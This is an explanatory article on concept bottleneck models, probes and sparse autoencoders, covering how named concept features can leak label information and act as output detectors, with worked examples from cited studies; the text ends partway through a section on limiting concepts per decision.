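# When learned concepts are really output detectors, and what that means for oversight

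## What is a concept feature, and when is it really an output detector?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many intermediate numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Several methods try to help people see what the network is working with by picking out a number or a direction inside it and naming it ("has a red wing", "this statement is true"). A number named in this way is a concept feature, where "concept" means any property that a person can recognise and name.

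A concept feature is sometimes an output detector, meaning that its value mainly tracks the correct answer to the network's task, or the answer the network is about to give, and only loosely tracks the property it is named after.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies and uses tumour grade as a concept. Grade is how abnormal the cancer cells look under a microscope, and a pathologist usually rates it from 1 to 4 (US National Cancer Institute, *Tumor Grade*). It differs from stage, which covers the tumour's size and how far the cancer has spread. Treatment also depends on the spread, so if the model has only grade to work with, training can push information about spread into the grade score. A tumour with nearly normal cells might then get a high "grade" because the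 cancer has spread and the patient needs aggressive treatment.

### Activations, labels and outputs

An activation is the value that one unit of a network, a neuron, takes for a given input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, called a vector, and the next layer computes its own vector from it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this works in a language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which successive layers then adjust to reflect the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

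Reading neurons one at a time mostly does not work because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that respond more selectively. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any of the numbers that represent an input, and "interpretable feature" for one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by defining a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a human reads. The description may not match the variable.

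The label is the correct answer to the task, as recorded in the training data. For the biopsy model, it is the right treatment for each past patient. Suppose there are only two treatments, surgery alone and surgery with chemotherapy. The output is the treatment the model recommends. Training adjusts the network to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so in a good model the two agree for nearly every patient. A feature that follows the label will therefore look almost exactly like a feature that follows the output.

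### Four ways to get a concept out of a network

The most direct way is to build the concepts in. A concept bottleneck model, in the form that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it, first predicts a fixed set of named concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone:

$$x \;\to\; \hat c = g(x) \;\to\; \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ is the concept encoder, $\hat c$ is the list of predicted concept values and $\hat y$ is the output. One of their applications is predicting the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, they can overwrite the predicted value for that concept and see how the predicted severity changes. This kind of edit is called an intervention.

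Training a bottleneck takes examples with both concept annotations and labels. In the joint version, the encoder and the final stage together minimise

$$L_Y(\hat y, y) + \lambda\, L_C(\hat c, c)$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors on the label $y$, $L_C$ measures errors on the true concepts $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the concept errors count. The term to watch is $L_Y$. It shrinks whenever the grade score helps to predict the treatment, whatever the reason, and researchers soon found real bottlenecks that exploited this.

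The final stage $f$ is often a linear head, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the features it receives. Many recent bottlenecks for images end in one, as Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, note. A linear head can also sit on top of a language model. In the design of Madsen and colleagues the score for a possible output $y$ splits into

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

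where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ (in the simplest case, its value times a weight) and the residual $\rho(y)$ is whatever reached the output without passing through a concept. If the weight from grade to chemotherapy is 2 and the grade score is 0.9, then grade adds 1.8 to the score for chemotherapy. This arithmetic is exact, but it is exact about the variable, and the name is a separate matter. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" feature that also contains hidden information about gender. The contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, while the description "sports" leaves something out.

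Probes and sparse autoencoders instead start from a network that is already trained. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version as a tool for studying intermediate layers, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the general recipe. One runs the network on examples for which the property is known, saves the activations $h$ of some layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the property from $h$. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$. A hospital could fit a probe for "high-grade tumour" to a diagnostic network that has no bottleneck.

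Belinkov warns that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probe's meaning also depends on the examples used to fit it. If every high-grade patient had chemotherapy and no low-grade patient did, the labels "high grade" and "had chemotherapy" are identical, and the probe could be detecting either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

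A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few active features at a time. With $h$ again for the activations, the equations that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give are

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

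The encoder turns $h$ into a longer list of features $a$, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the active features' directions to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the features non-negative. Training penalises the reconstruction error $\|\hat h - h\|^2$ and keeps $a$ sparse, either by also penalising its size or by setting all but the $K$ largest entries to zero.

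Features are named after they are learned. Peng and colleagues point out that the designers of a bottleneck instead choose their concepts before training. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the usual procedure for naming features, in which another language model receives the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they share, such as "legal clauses". This description is based on the inputs that activate the feature, and Arad and colleagues stress that these inputs need not reveal how the feature affects the output.

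### When the name stops fitting

In a bottleneck, every concept feature is supposed to influence the output. Raising the grade score, for example, raises the score for chemotherapy, and that effect alone doesn't make the grade feature an output detector. A feature can be identified as an output detector when the concept and the answer disagree and its value matches the answer. For instance, the grade score might be high for nearly normal cells in a patient who needs chemotherapy for some other reason, or low for very abnormal cells in a patient who needs surgery alone.

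An overseer reads concept features to check the grounds for a decision, but a "grade" score that just encodes the decision will match it whether the decision is right or wrong. Correcting such a score is also unsafe because, as Parisini and colleagues explain, the correction changes the recommendation in a way that has no causal connection to what grade means clinically.

"The answer" is still ambiguous. It could mean the correct label, the model's output, or the expected answer, which is the one the situation calls for. The label and the output differ whenever the model makes a mistake, and the expected answer need not be correct. Jayabahu uses a game in which a language model should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, so the expected answer to a rival is always false. In a medical version, a teaching hospital might instruct the model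 to recommend the wrong treatment during an exercise so that students can catch the error. Four patients are then enough to tell the candidates apart.

| Patient | True grade | Label | Expected answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | high | chemotherapy | chemotherapy | chemotherapy |
| Cancer has spread | low | chemotherapy | chemotherapy | chemotherapy |
| Cancer has spread, model errs | low | chemotherapy | chemotherapy | surgery alone |
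| Cancer has spread, teaching exercise | low | chemotherapy | surgery alone | surgery alone |

Suppose that a feature called "grade" is high for the ordinary case. That is no help, since it would be high whichever column it followed. If it is also high for the patient whose cancer has spread, it is following some version of the answer. In the teaching exercise a feature that follows the label stays high, and one that follows either the expected answer or the output drops. Only the model's mistake separates these last possibilities, and Jayabahu notes that for a model which never errs, the evaluation cannot separate them at all. (When the model answers with a letter, Jayabahu also keeps track of the letter itself, because a feature could follow the symbol and ignore what it stands for.)

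A probe for whether a language model's answer is correct may instead detect something closely related to the model's output, which is whether the model would call the answer correct when asked. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates this self-judgement from objective correctness. Because the two usually agree, only correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses can show which one the probe detects.

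### Legitimate prediction and plain error

Grade should predict treatment. The National Cancer Institute lists it as a factor in treatment planning, along with stage, the tumour's genetic features, age and general health, and adds that a high-grade cancer may require more aggressive treatment right away. A perfectly accurate grade score will therefore predict chemotherapy fairly well, and a bottleneck would be useless if the score did not. A concept also doesn't have to cause the label to predict it. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict the severity of arthritis. Swelling can be an excellent predictor even if inducing it would not cause arthritis.

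What counts against a feature is information about the label beyond what the true concept carries. Researchers call this leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the kind that concerns the label by the inequality

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where $C$ is the true concept, $\hat C$ the feature, $Y$ the label and $I$ the mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose that half of all tumours are high-grade, and that 90% of patients with high-grade tumours need chemotherapy against 10% of the others. Half of all patients then need chemotherapy, so the treatment amounts to one full bit of uncertainty, and the true grade supplies about 0.53 bits of it. A grade score that supplies 0.53 bits passes this test. One that supplies 0.7 has picked up something other than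 grade, and one that supplies the whole bit gives the treatment away.

Random errors, such as those caused by blurred slides, instead push the score's information below 0.53 bits. Parisini and colleagues treat such a shortfall as poor concept learning, a different fault from leakage. Errors from blur affect both treatment groups alike, while an output detector's errors are biased towards the answer. So one can hold the true grade fixed and check whether the score still differs between patients who need chemotherapy and those who do not. This check needs some caution because grade is a coarse scale. Among grade 2 tumours, the ones that look slightly worse may also be the ones that doctors treat more aggressively, and a score that reflects this difference in appearance is still measuring how the cells look.

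An accurate concept score can still be partly an output detector. Suppose two patients have high-grade tumours but only the first needs chemotherapy, and the model gives them grade scores of 0.97 and 0.85. Both scores count as correct when rounded at 0.5, but a linear head receives the unrounded values and can use the difference to predict who needs chemotherapy. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat leakage as a matter of degree, and hold that the model's reasoning becomes obscure to a human overseer in proportion to it.

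The room for leakage depends on what the named concepts leave out. In the example above, grade leaves 0.47 bits of the treatment unexplained, so grade alone is an incomplete concept set, meaning one that does not fully determine the label. Joint training pushes the score to encode whatever part of those 0.47 bits the biopsy image contains. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that some of the resulting leakage is benign.

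## How did researchers find that bottleneck concepts carry the answer?

Turning an ordinary image network into a concept bottleneck takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and added a loss that tied each neuron to its concept. The later layers received only those neurons' outputs. They tested this on two datasets that many later studies reused. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, each labelled with the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale, and ten concepts graded by radiologists, such as the narrowing of the joint space. The second, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of birds, each labelled with one of 200 species, and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

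### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder $g$ and the final stage $f$. Independent training fits the two parts separately, both on true data:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

The sums run over the training examples. Here $f$ learns from true concepts, although it receives predicted ones once the model is in use. Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the final stage to its predictions:

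$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the combined loss given earlier, $L_Y + \lambda L_C$. Only joint training lets errors on the label change the encoder. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the concept term vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large $\lambda$ brings it close to sequential training.

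Joint training looked like the best of the three schemes. On the birds, it got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. A network with no concepts got it wrong 17.5% of the time. Joint training did not seem to make the concept predictions less accurate, since their average error was 3.1%, slightly better than the 3.4% of the other two schemes. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the predicted concepts matched the true ones.

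In one case, however, correcting the concepts did not help. When they trained a joint model on the X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$ and then replaced its predicted concepts with the true values, its predictions of severity got slightly worse. They attributed this to concepts that had aligned poorly because training favoured the label too heavily. In hindsight, it was an early sign that the final stage was using information in the predicted values that the true values lack.

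### One concept that did the work of ten

A real bottleneck should perform much worse if it can pass on only one concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* For each of the ten concepts, they trained a model with only that concept in the bottleneck and compared it with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the concept's true value. If the bottleneck carries only that concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle. The table gives root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true severity.

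| Model | Lowest error with one concept | Highest error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models predicted severity almost as well from one concept's feature as from all ten. For one concept, the true value leaves an error of 0.80, while the joint model's feature for that concept leaves 0.44. So a feature meant to represent one clinical sign held most of the model's information about severity. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that there was, in effect, no bottleneck. They point out that a concept usually has only a few possible values, while the feature is a real number, which leaves room for extra information about the label.

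They judged the sequential and independent models to be about level with the oracle, and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as claimed. Calling the sequential model level with the oracle was a bit generous, because its error is lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equal for the other. A month later, another group showed how an encoder can produce such an advantage without any training on the label.

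### What a wing detector responds to

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen value, to see which parts of a photograph drive each concept feature. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to bottlenecks, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. But independent models, whose encoders never train on the species, produced the same kind of map, so pressure from the label loss cannot be the whole explanation.

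A likely cause is how Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy annotations. They took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow is labelled "black wings", even if the wings are out of view. Each concept label then depends only on the species. An encoder that recognises a crow by its beak will get "black wings" right for every crow, and the concept loss won't penalise it for ignoring the wings. Its wing feature is a species detector, even though the species never appeared in its loss.

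Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found support for this explanation with pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts are the cards present and the label is the poker hand. When the cards came in many combinations, most concept features drew 70% to 80% of their positive saliency from the right card. In another version, every hand of a given rank contained the same three cards, and most of the saliency maps were wrong. For example, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so no training image could separate them, which is perfect aliasing again. Models trained on that version still reached a concept accuracy of 99.99%.

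So a bottleneck can learn to use the right part of the image if the annotations are accurate and the concepts occur in varied combinations, but in practice it often does not. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered parts of the input irrelevant to a concept and found that in many models the concept's value changed anyway. They treat this problem as separate from leakage. A "red fruit" feature that responds to the fruit bowl is unreliable even if the bowl carries no information about the label.

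### Leakage from an encoder that never trained on the label

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept scores can carry information about the label even when the encoder is trained without it, rather than jointly with the label predictor. The researchers removed every 4 and every 5 from a standard collection of handwritten digits, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as their only two concepts. Both are false for every remaining image, so their true values can't help distinguish one image from another. The researchers trained an encoder on these two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to predict from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected if the scores carried no information, since half of the digits were odd.

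The scores carry extra information because they are soft, meaning graded rather than a plain yes or no. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Even if all the images are on the "not 4" side, a 9 can lie closer to the boundary than a 0, so the score preserves part of the arrangement of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores with each image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (their first principal component). This position has a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score, and it predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

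This route differs from the one Margeloiu and colleagues found. In joint training, the label loss pushes information into the concept scores. In sequential training, the information is a by-product of learning the concepts, and the final stage learns to use it because that stage trains on the same scores. Independent training avoids this second route because its final stage trains only on the true concept values.

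In a second demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues scattered points on a plane, divided them among three mutually exclusive concepts, and drew a label boundary that cut across the concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept for 87.0% of the points, yet a final stage trained on its scores predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, more than 20 points better than the true concepts did. When the researchers squashed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped to 89.5%. The concepts had not changed, so neither figure measures how well they explain the label.

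In their third test, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the label needs. Three independent concepts record whether the numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are. The bottleneck had features for only the first two. With the true values of those two concepts, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because they agree half of the time and determine the label, and otherwise the label depends on $z$, which is equally likely to be positive or not. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The true values of the two concepts reach 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999.

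So information about $z$ had to be in the features for $x$ and $y$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ these features still detected their own concepts with an AUROC of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also detected whether $z$ was positive, with an AUROC of about 0.75. That should have been 0.5, since $z$ is unrelated to $x$ and $y$. Anyone who checked only whether the features detect their own concepts would have missed this problem.

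### Why leakage pays, and what hard concepts prevent

By 2022 it was clear that soft scores leak. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez set out to explain why models come to depend on this leakage. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and tails, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But the encoder can score fur slightly above tail for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, and the final stage can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

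Training would favour this because it lowers the total loss, even at $\lambda = 1$, where concept errors count in full. Suppose the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Lowering the fur score from 0.97 to 0.95 for an animal that does have fur adds about 0.02 to the concept loss, while going from a coin flip between cat and dog to near certainty removes about 0.69 from the label loss.

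Havasi and colleagues trace the problem to two shortcomings. The concept set is incomplete, as in the fur and tail example, and a standard encoder scores each concept separately, so it cannot express how concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurry animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a score of 0.5. Drawing yes or no separately for each concept would produce an impossible animal, with both or neither, half the time. A final stage that receives the soft scores can learn that this pattern means "one or the other".

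In their bird results, a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ identified the right species in 82.1% of the photographs but got the concepts right in only 0.1%, compared with 72.8% and 48.1% for an independently trained model with soft scores. A photograph's concepts count as correct here only if all 112 are right. If a model got each concept wrong 3.1% of the time, as the joint model of Koh and colleagues did, and its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right in only about 3% of photographs. The joint model may therefore still have been quite accurate per concept, but the gap between 0.1% and 48.1% is real. The gap would be consistent with a joint encoder that changes a few concepts in almost every photograph to signal the species, while the independent model's errors are concentrated in difficult photographs.

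The direct countermeasure is a hard bottleneck, which passes only yes-or-no values to a final stage trained on the true concepts. Those values have no decimals that could carry extra information about the answer. In the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s, rounding would turn both scores into "no" for practically every image. On the bird photographs, the hard model of Havasi and colleagues got the species right for 79.5% of images. It got the full set of concepts right for 68.0%, compared with 48.1% for the soft independent model. Hardness can't explain all of that gap, because neither model's encoder trains on the species and the hard model made 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft one.

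Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced real concepts with random ones, each defined by an arbitrary plane dividing the space of images. With 100 of these, soft scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy, and hard values did so with 78.3%. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) cite this as weaker leakage in hard concepts, but Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard bottleneck has no leakage by definition.

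What counts as leakage here depends largely on the comparison. If leakage means information beyond what the true concept carries, the 78.3% mostly doesn't count, because an image's true position relative to 100 planes carries a lot of information about the image. The extra 14 points from the soft scores do count. But "by definition" also goes a little too far, because hard values can follow the species the encoder predicts instead of the attributes in the photograph. If an encoder fills in attributes based on the species and mistakes a crow for a blackbird, it will report a blackbird's wings.

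Leakage also appears in later models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of bottleneck, using a single training run for each, and found extra label information in the concepts of an ordinary one and two newer designs. The fourth scored near zero for leakage, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### When the feature for concept 1 becomes the label

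In all of these cases the concept feature still detected its concept to some degree. Parisini and colleagues built a small example in which the features mostly fail to do so. The label is "concept 1 OR concept 2", so it is positive if at least one of the two concepts is present. Each concept is present when a hidden number, drawn from a bell curve, is positive. The model receives seven trigonometric functions of the hidden numbers and must work out the concepts from them. The researchers generated 10,000 examples and used 70% of them for training.

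This task can be solved without leakage, because the two concepts fully determine the label and a linear head can compute OR by adding them and checking whether the sum is above one half. Parisini and colleagues compared a hard bottleneck with two jointly trained soft ones, at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The models differed mainly in how strongly training enforced the concepts. The researchers then plotted each model's values for concept 1 on test examples.

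In the hard model, the values were close to 0 or 1, like those of the true concept, except for a small peak near 0.5 for examples where the encoder's prediction was uncertain. At $\lambda = 1$, the values also varied with concept 2 and with the label, although concept accuracy was nearly the same as in the hard model. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the feature named "concept 1" strongly predicted the label, and its distribution looked more like the label's than concept 1's.

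A small $\lambda$ can let the model lower its total loss by scoring a concept incorrectly. Suppose concept 1 is absent and concept 2 is present, so the label is positive. Giving concept 1 a score of 0.9 is an error, with a logarithmic loss of 2.3. At $\lambda = 0.01$, this adds only 0.023 to the total loss. If the false score raises the model's confidence in the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99, the label loss falls by about 0.095, four times as much. At $\lambda = 1$, the error would add the full 2.3, far more than the reduction in label loss.

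Suppose the collapse is complete, so the feature for concept 1 copies the label. If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, we can calculate the feature's accuracy from four equally likely cases.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Does the label match concept 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | negative | yes |
| absent | present | positive | no |
| present | absent | positive | yes |
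| present | present | positive | yes |

The feature that copies the label is right in three cases out of four, which gives it a respectable concept accuracy of 75%. The feature for concept 2 could also copy the label and score 75%, and the model would then display the same number as two different concepts. The chest X-ray bottlenecks that Furby and colleagues trained had an average concept accuracy of 75.2%. That figure doesn't show that they had collapsed, but it can't rule it out either.

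The label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The true concept 1 accounts for 0.31 of them, while the copy accounts for all 0.81, so half a bit has leaked. The copy is always right when concept 1 is present, but only half the time when concept 1 is absent. All of its mistakes fall in the second row of the table, where it is always wrong, so a test on examples from that row alone would expose it.

The 75% depends on the coins being independent, but real concepts tend to occur together. Parisini and colleagues can set the correlation between the hidden numbers in their generator, and elsewhere they use 0.25 and 0.75. The second row becomes rarer as the correlation rises, so a copy of the label would match concept 1 in 79% of cases at a correlation of 0.25 and 88% at 0.75.

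## Why can meaningless concepts work as well as meaningful ones?

Many newer bottlenecks don't need the human annotations that Koh and colleagues needed for every concept. Their designers freeze a trained image network, called the backbone, and ask a language model to list visual properties of each class. A vision-language model, which scores how well a text matches an image, then supplies the concept labels. The resulting models are often nearly as accurate as the backbone without a bottleneck. This accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are good, because some of these designs are about as accurate when the concepts are nonsense.

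### Two linear layers make one

Take LF-CBM, a "label-free" bottleneck from 2023. The backbone turns an image into a list of features $h$. The concept layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_c$ with one row per concept, and the classifier multiplies the resulting concept scores by a second matrix $W_f$:

$$\hat y = W_f\,(W_c\, h) = (W_f W_c)\, h = W h$$

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the whole model is one linear classifier on the backbone's features, whatever names the rows of $W_c$ have. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. Training the two matrices one after the other, as LF-CBM does, doesn't avoid this problem.

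The researchers tested this on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs of 100 kinds of object. They replaced relevant concepts written by GPT-3 with 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs", or with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. Linear bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly. Their explanations then listed terms such as "jurisprudentes", each with its contribution to the answer.

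A small example shows how this works. Suppose the backbone has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the best classifier is $x_1 - x_2$, which has the weights $(1, -1)$. We pick two arbitrary directions, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and call them "red wing" and "long beak":

$$c_1 = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad c_2 = 3x_1 + x_2$$

Weights of −0.8 and 0.6 on these concepts recover the classifier exactly:

$$-0.8\,c_1 + 0.6\,c_2 = (-0.8 + 1.8)\,x_1 + (-1.6 + 0.6)\,x_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

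For an image with features $(5, 2)$, "red wing" scores 9 and "long beak" scores 17. In the explanation, the beak would add 10.2 and the wing would take away 7.2, leaving 3, which equals $5 - 2$. The arithmetic is right even though we made up both names.

This works whenever the classifier's weights are a weighted sum of the concept directions, which means they lie in the span of those directions. If the second concept were $(2, 4)$, every weighted sum would be a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so none could equal $(1, -1)$. With many classes, the weights for each class must lie in the span. A set of concepts with as many independent directions as there are features can reproduce any linear classifier, and directions drawn at random from a bell curve are practically certain to be independent.

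Fewer concepts recover part of the classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound on the average squared error when a linear classifier has to work through $k$ random concepts instead of reading all $d$ features:

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights to be recovered, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The factor $1 - k/d$ appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The backbone that several of these studies use for bird photographs has 512 features, so 512 random concepts are enough to recover $w$ completely.

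Far fewer concepts are often enough, because the features of real images don't vary in every possible direction. If the third of three features always equals the sum of the other two, two concepts will generally be enough. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the features lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts almost surely allow exact recovery. If the features lie on a curved surface instead, the number of concepts needed still depends mostly on $m$ and only logarithmically on $d$, but the classifier may have to be non-linear to use them.

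### A classifier that learns the wrong code

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared random concept layers with trained ones of the same size on three collections of photographs and a synthetic dataset. The trained layers did only marginally better. The accuracy of the final answer is therefore almost no evidence of whether the trained concepts were right, since the classifier would do well with accurate concepts and does nearly as well with random ones.

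To get better evidence, they tested the concepts with a classifier that could not adapt to them. Their synthetic dataset, Elements, contains simple objects with a known colour, shape and texture, so there is a correct rule for getting from the concepts to the class. They gave each concept layer two classifiers, one trained on that layer's own scores and one fixed to the correct rule. Random guessing would be about 3% accurate.

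| Training data for the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from the task, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

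CLIP is a vision-language model, and Grounding DINO is a detector that looks for objects described in words. The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the correct rule does little better than guessing. It has learned to decode the scores whether or not they measure the concepts they are named after.

Concept accuracy is also misleading in the last row. Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts, and a detector that mostly outputs "absent" will usually be right if each concept is uncommon. The second row shows that annotation errors aren't always harmful. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but errors that correlate with image features become part of the learned concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water.

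### Does a non-linear encoder help?

Tapli and colleagues propose breaking the chain of matrices by putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers of the concept encoder. After this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but it had made almost no difference in the linear version.

The choice of concepts now matters, since replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowers the non-linear model's accuracy by 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. That drop is only partly reassuring, because about 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

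Tapli and colleagues hold that the ReLU prevents the model from bypassing the concepts. That is too strong, because a wide enough layer can pass its input through unchanged:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$$

For $t = 5$ this gives $5 - 0$, and for $t = -5$ it gives $0 - 5$. Four hidden units can therefore carry both features of the earlier example, and the next layer can form $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $3x_1 + x_2$ from them. The network can then still use these arbitrary concepts, with later weights that undo them.

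Training might not reach this solution, because the encoder learns to match the scores of a vision-language model. But those scores have a linearity problem too. The model represents the image and the text as vectors, and the score is essentially their dot product, so a random string is an arbitrary direction in the model's space. Even an encoder that reproduced every score perfectly would give the classifier arbitrary projections of the image, which the classifier could combine as before. This may explain much of the remaining 60%, although Tapli and colleagues did not test it.

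Moving the non-linearity to the concept scores doesn't solve the problem either. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider random concepts whose scores pass through an invertible function such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A classifier that first applies the inverse function recovers the original features exactly, under the same condition on the number of concepts. A linear classifier can't apply the inverse, but it may not need to if the scores are small, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997.

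The non-linear encoder also lowers accuracy. With relevant concepts on ImageNet100, the linear bottleneck reached 87.96% and the non-linear one 82.27%, while a linear classifier on the backbone's features reached 91.30%. Tapli and colleagues raised the non-linear bottleneck's accuracy to as much as 85.56% by also training the final layer to imitate the classifier on the backbone's features. This is an odd remedy for a bypass, since it trains the bottleneck to reproduce a model that never used concepts. They acknowledge that models trained this way still need checks for leakage.

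They also suggest screening a concept set before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score the same. How well the screen works depends on the model that supplies the scores. With a vision-language model called SAIL, relevant concepts for ImageNet100 had an entropy of 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. With CLIP, the two were nearly equal, at 4.479 and 4.480, and on the bird photographs the Roman law terms had lower entropy than the real bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46).

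### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

Random concepts are usually useful only in combination. In the two-feature example, neither $(1, 2)$ nor $(3, 1)$ is much use alone. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the better of the two accounts for only 20% of the variation in $x_1 - x_2$. A model limited to a few concepts per class should therefore do badly with random concepts and well with individually informative ones.

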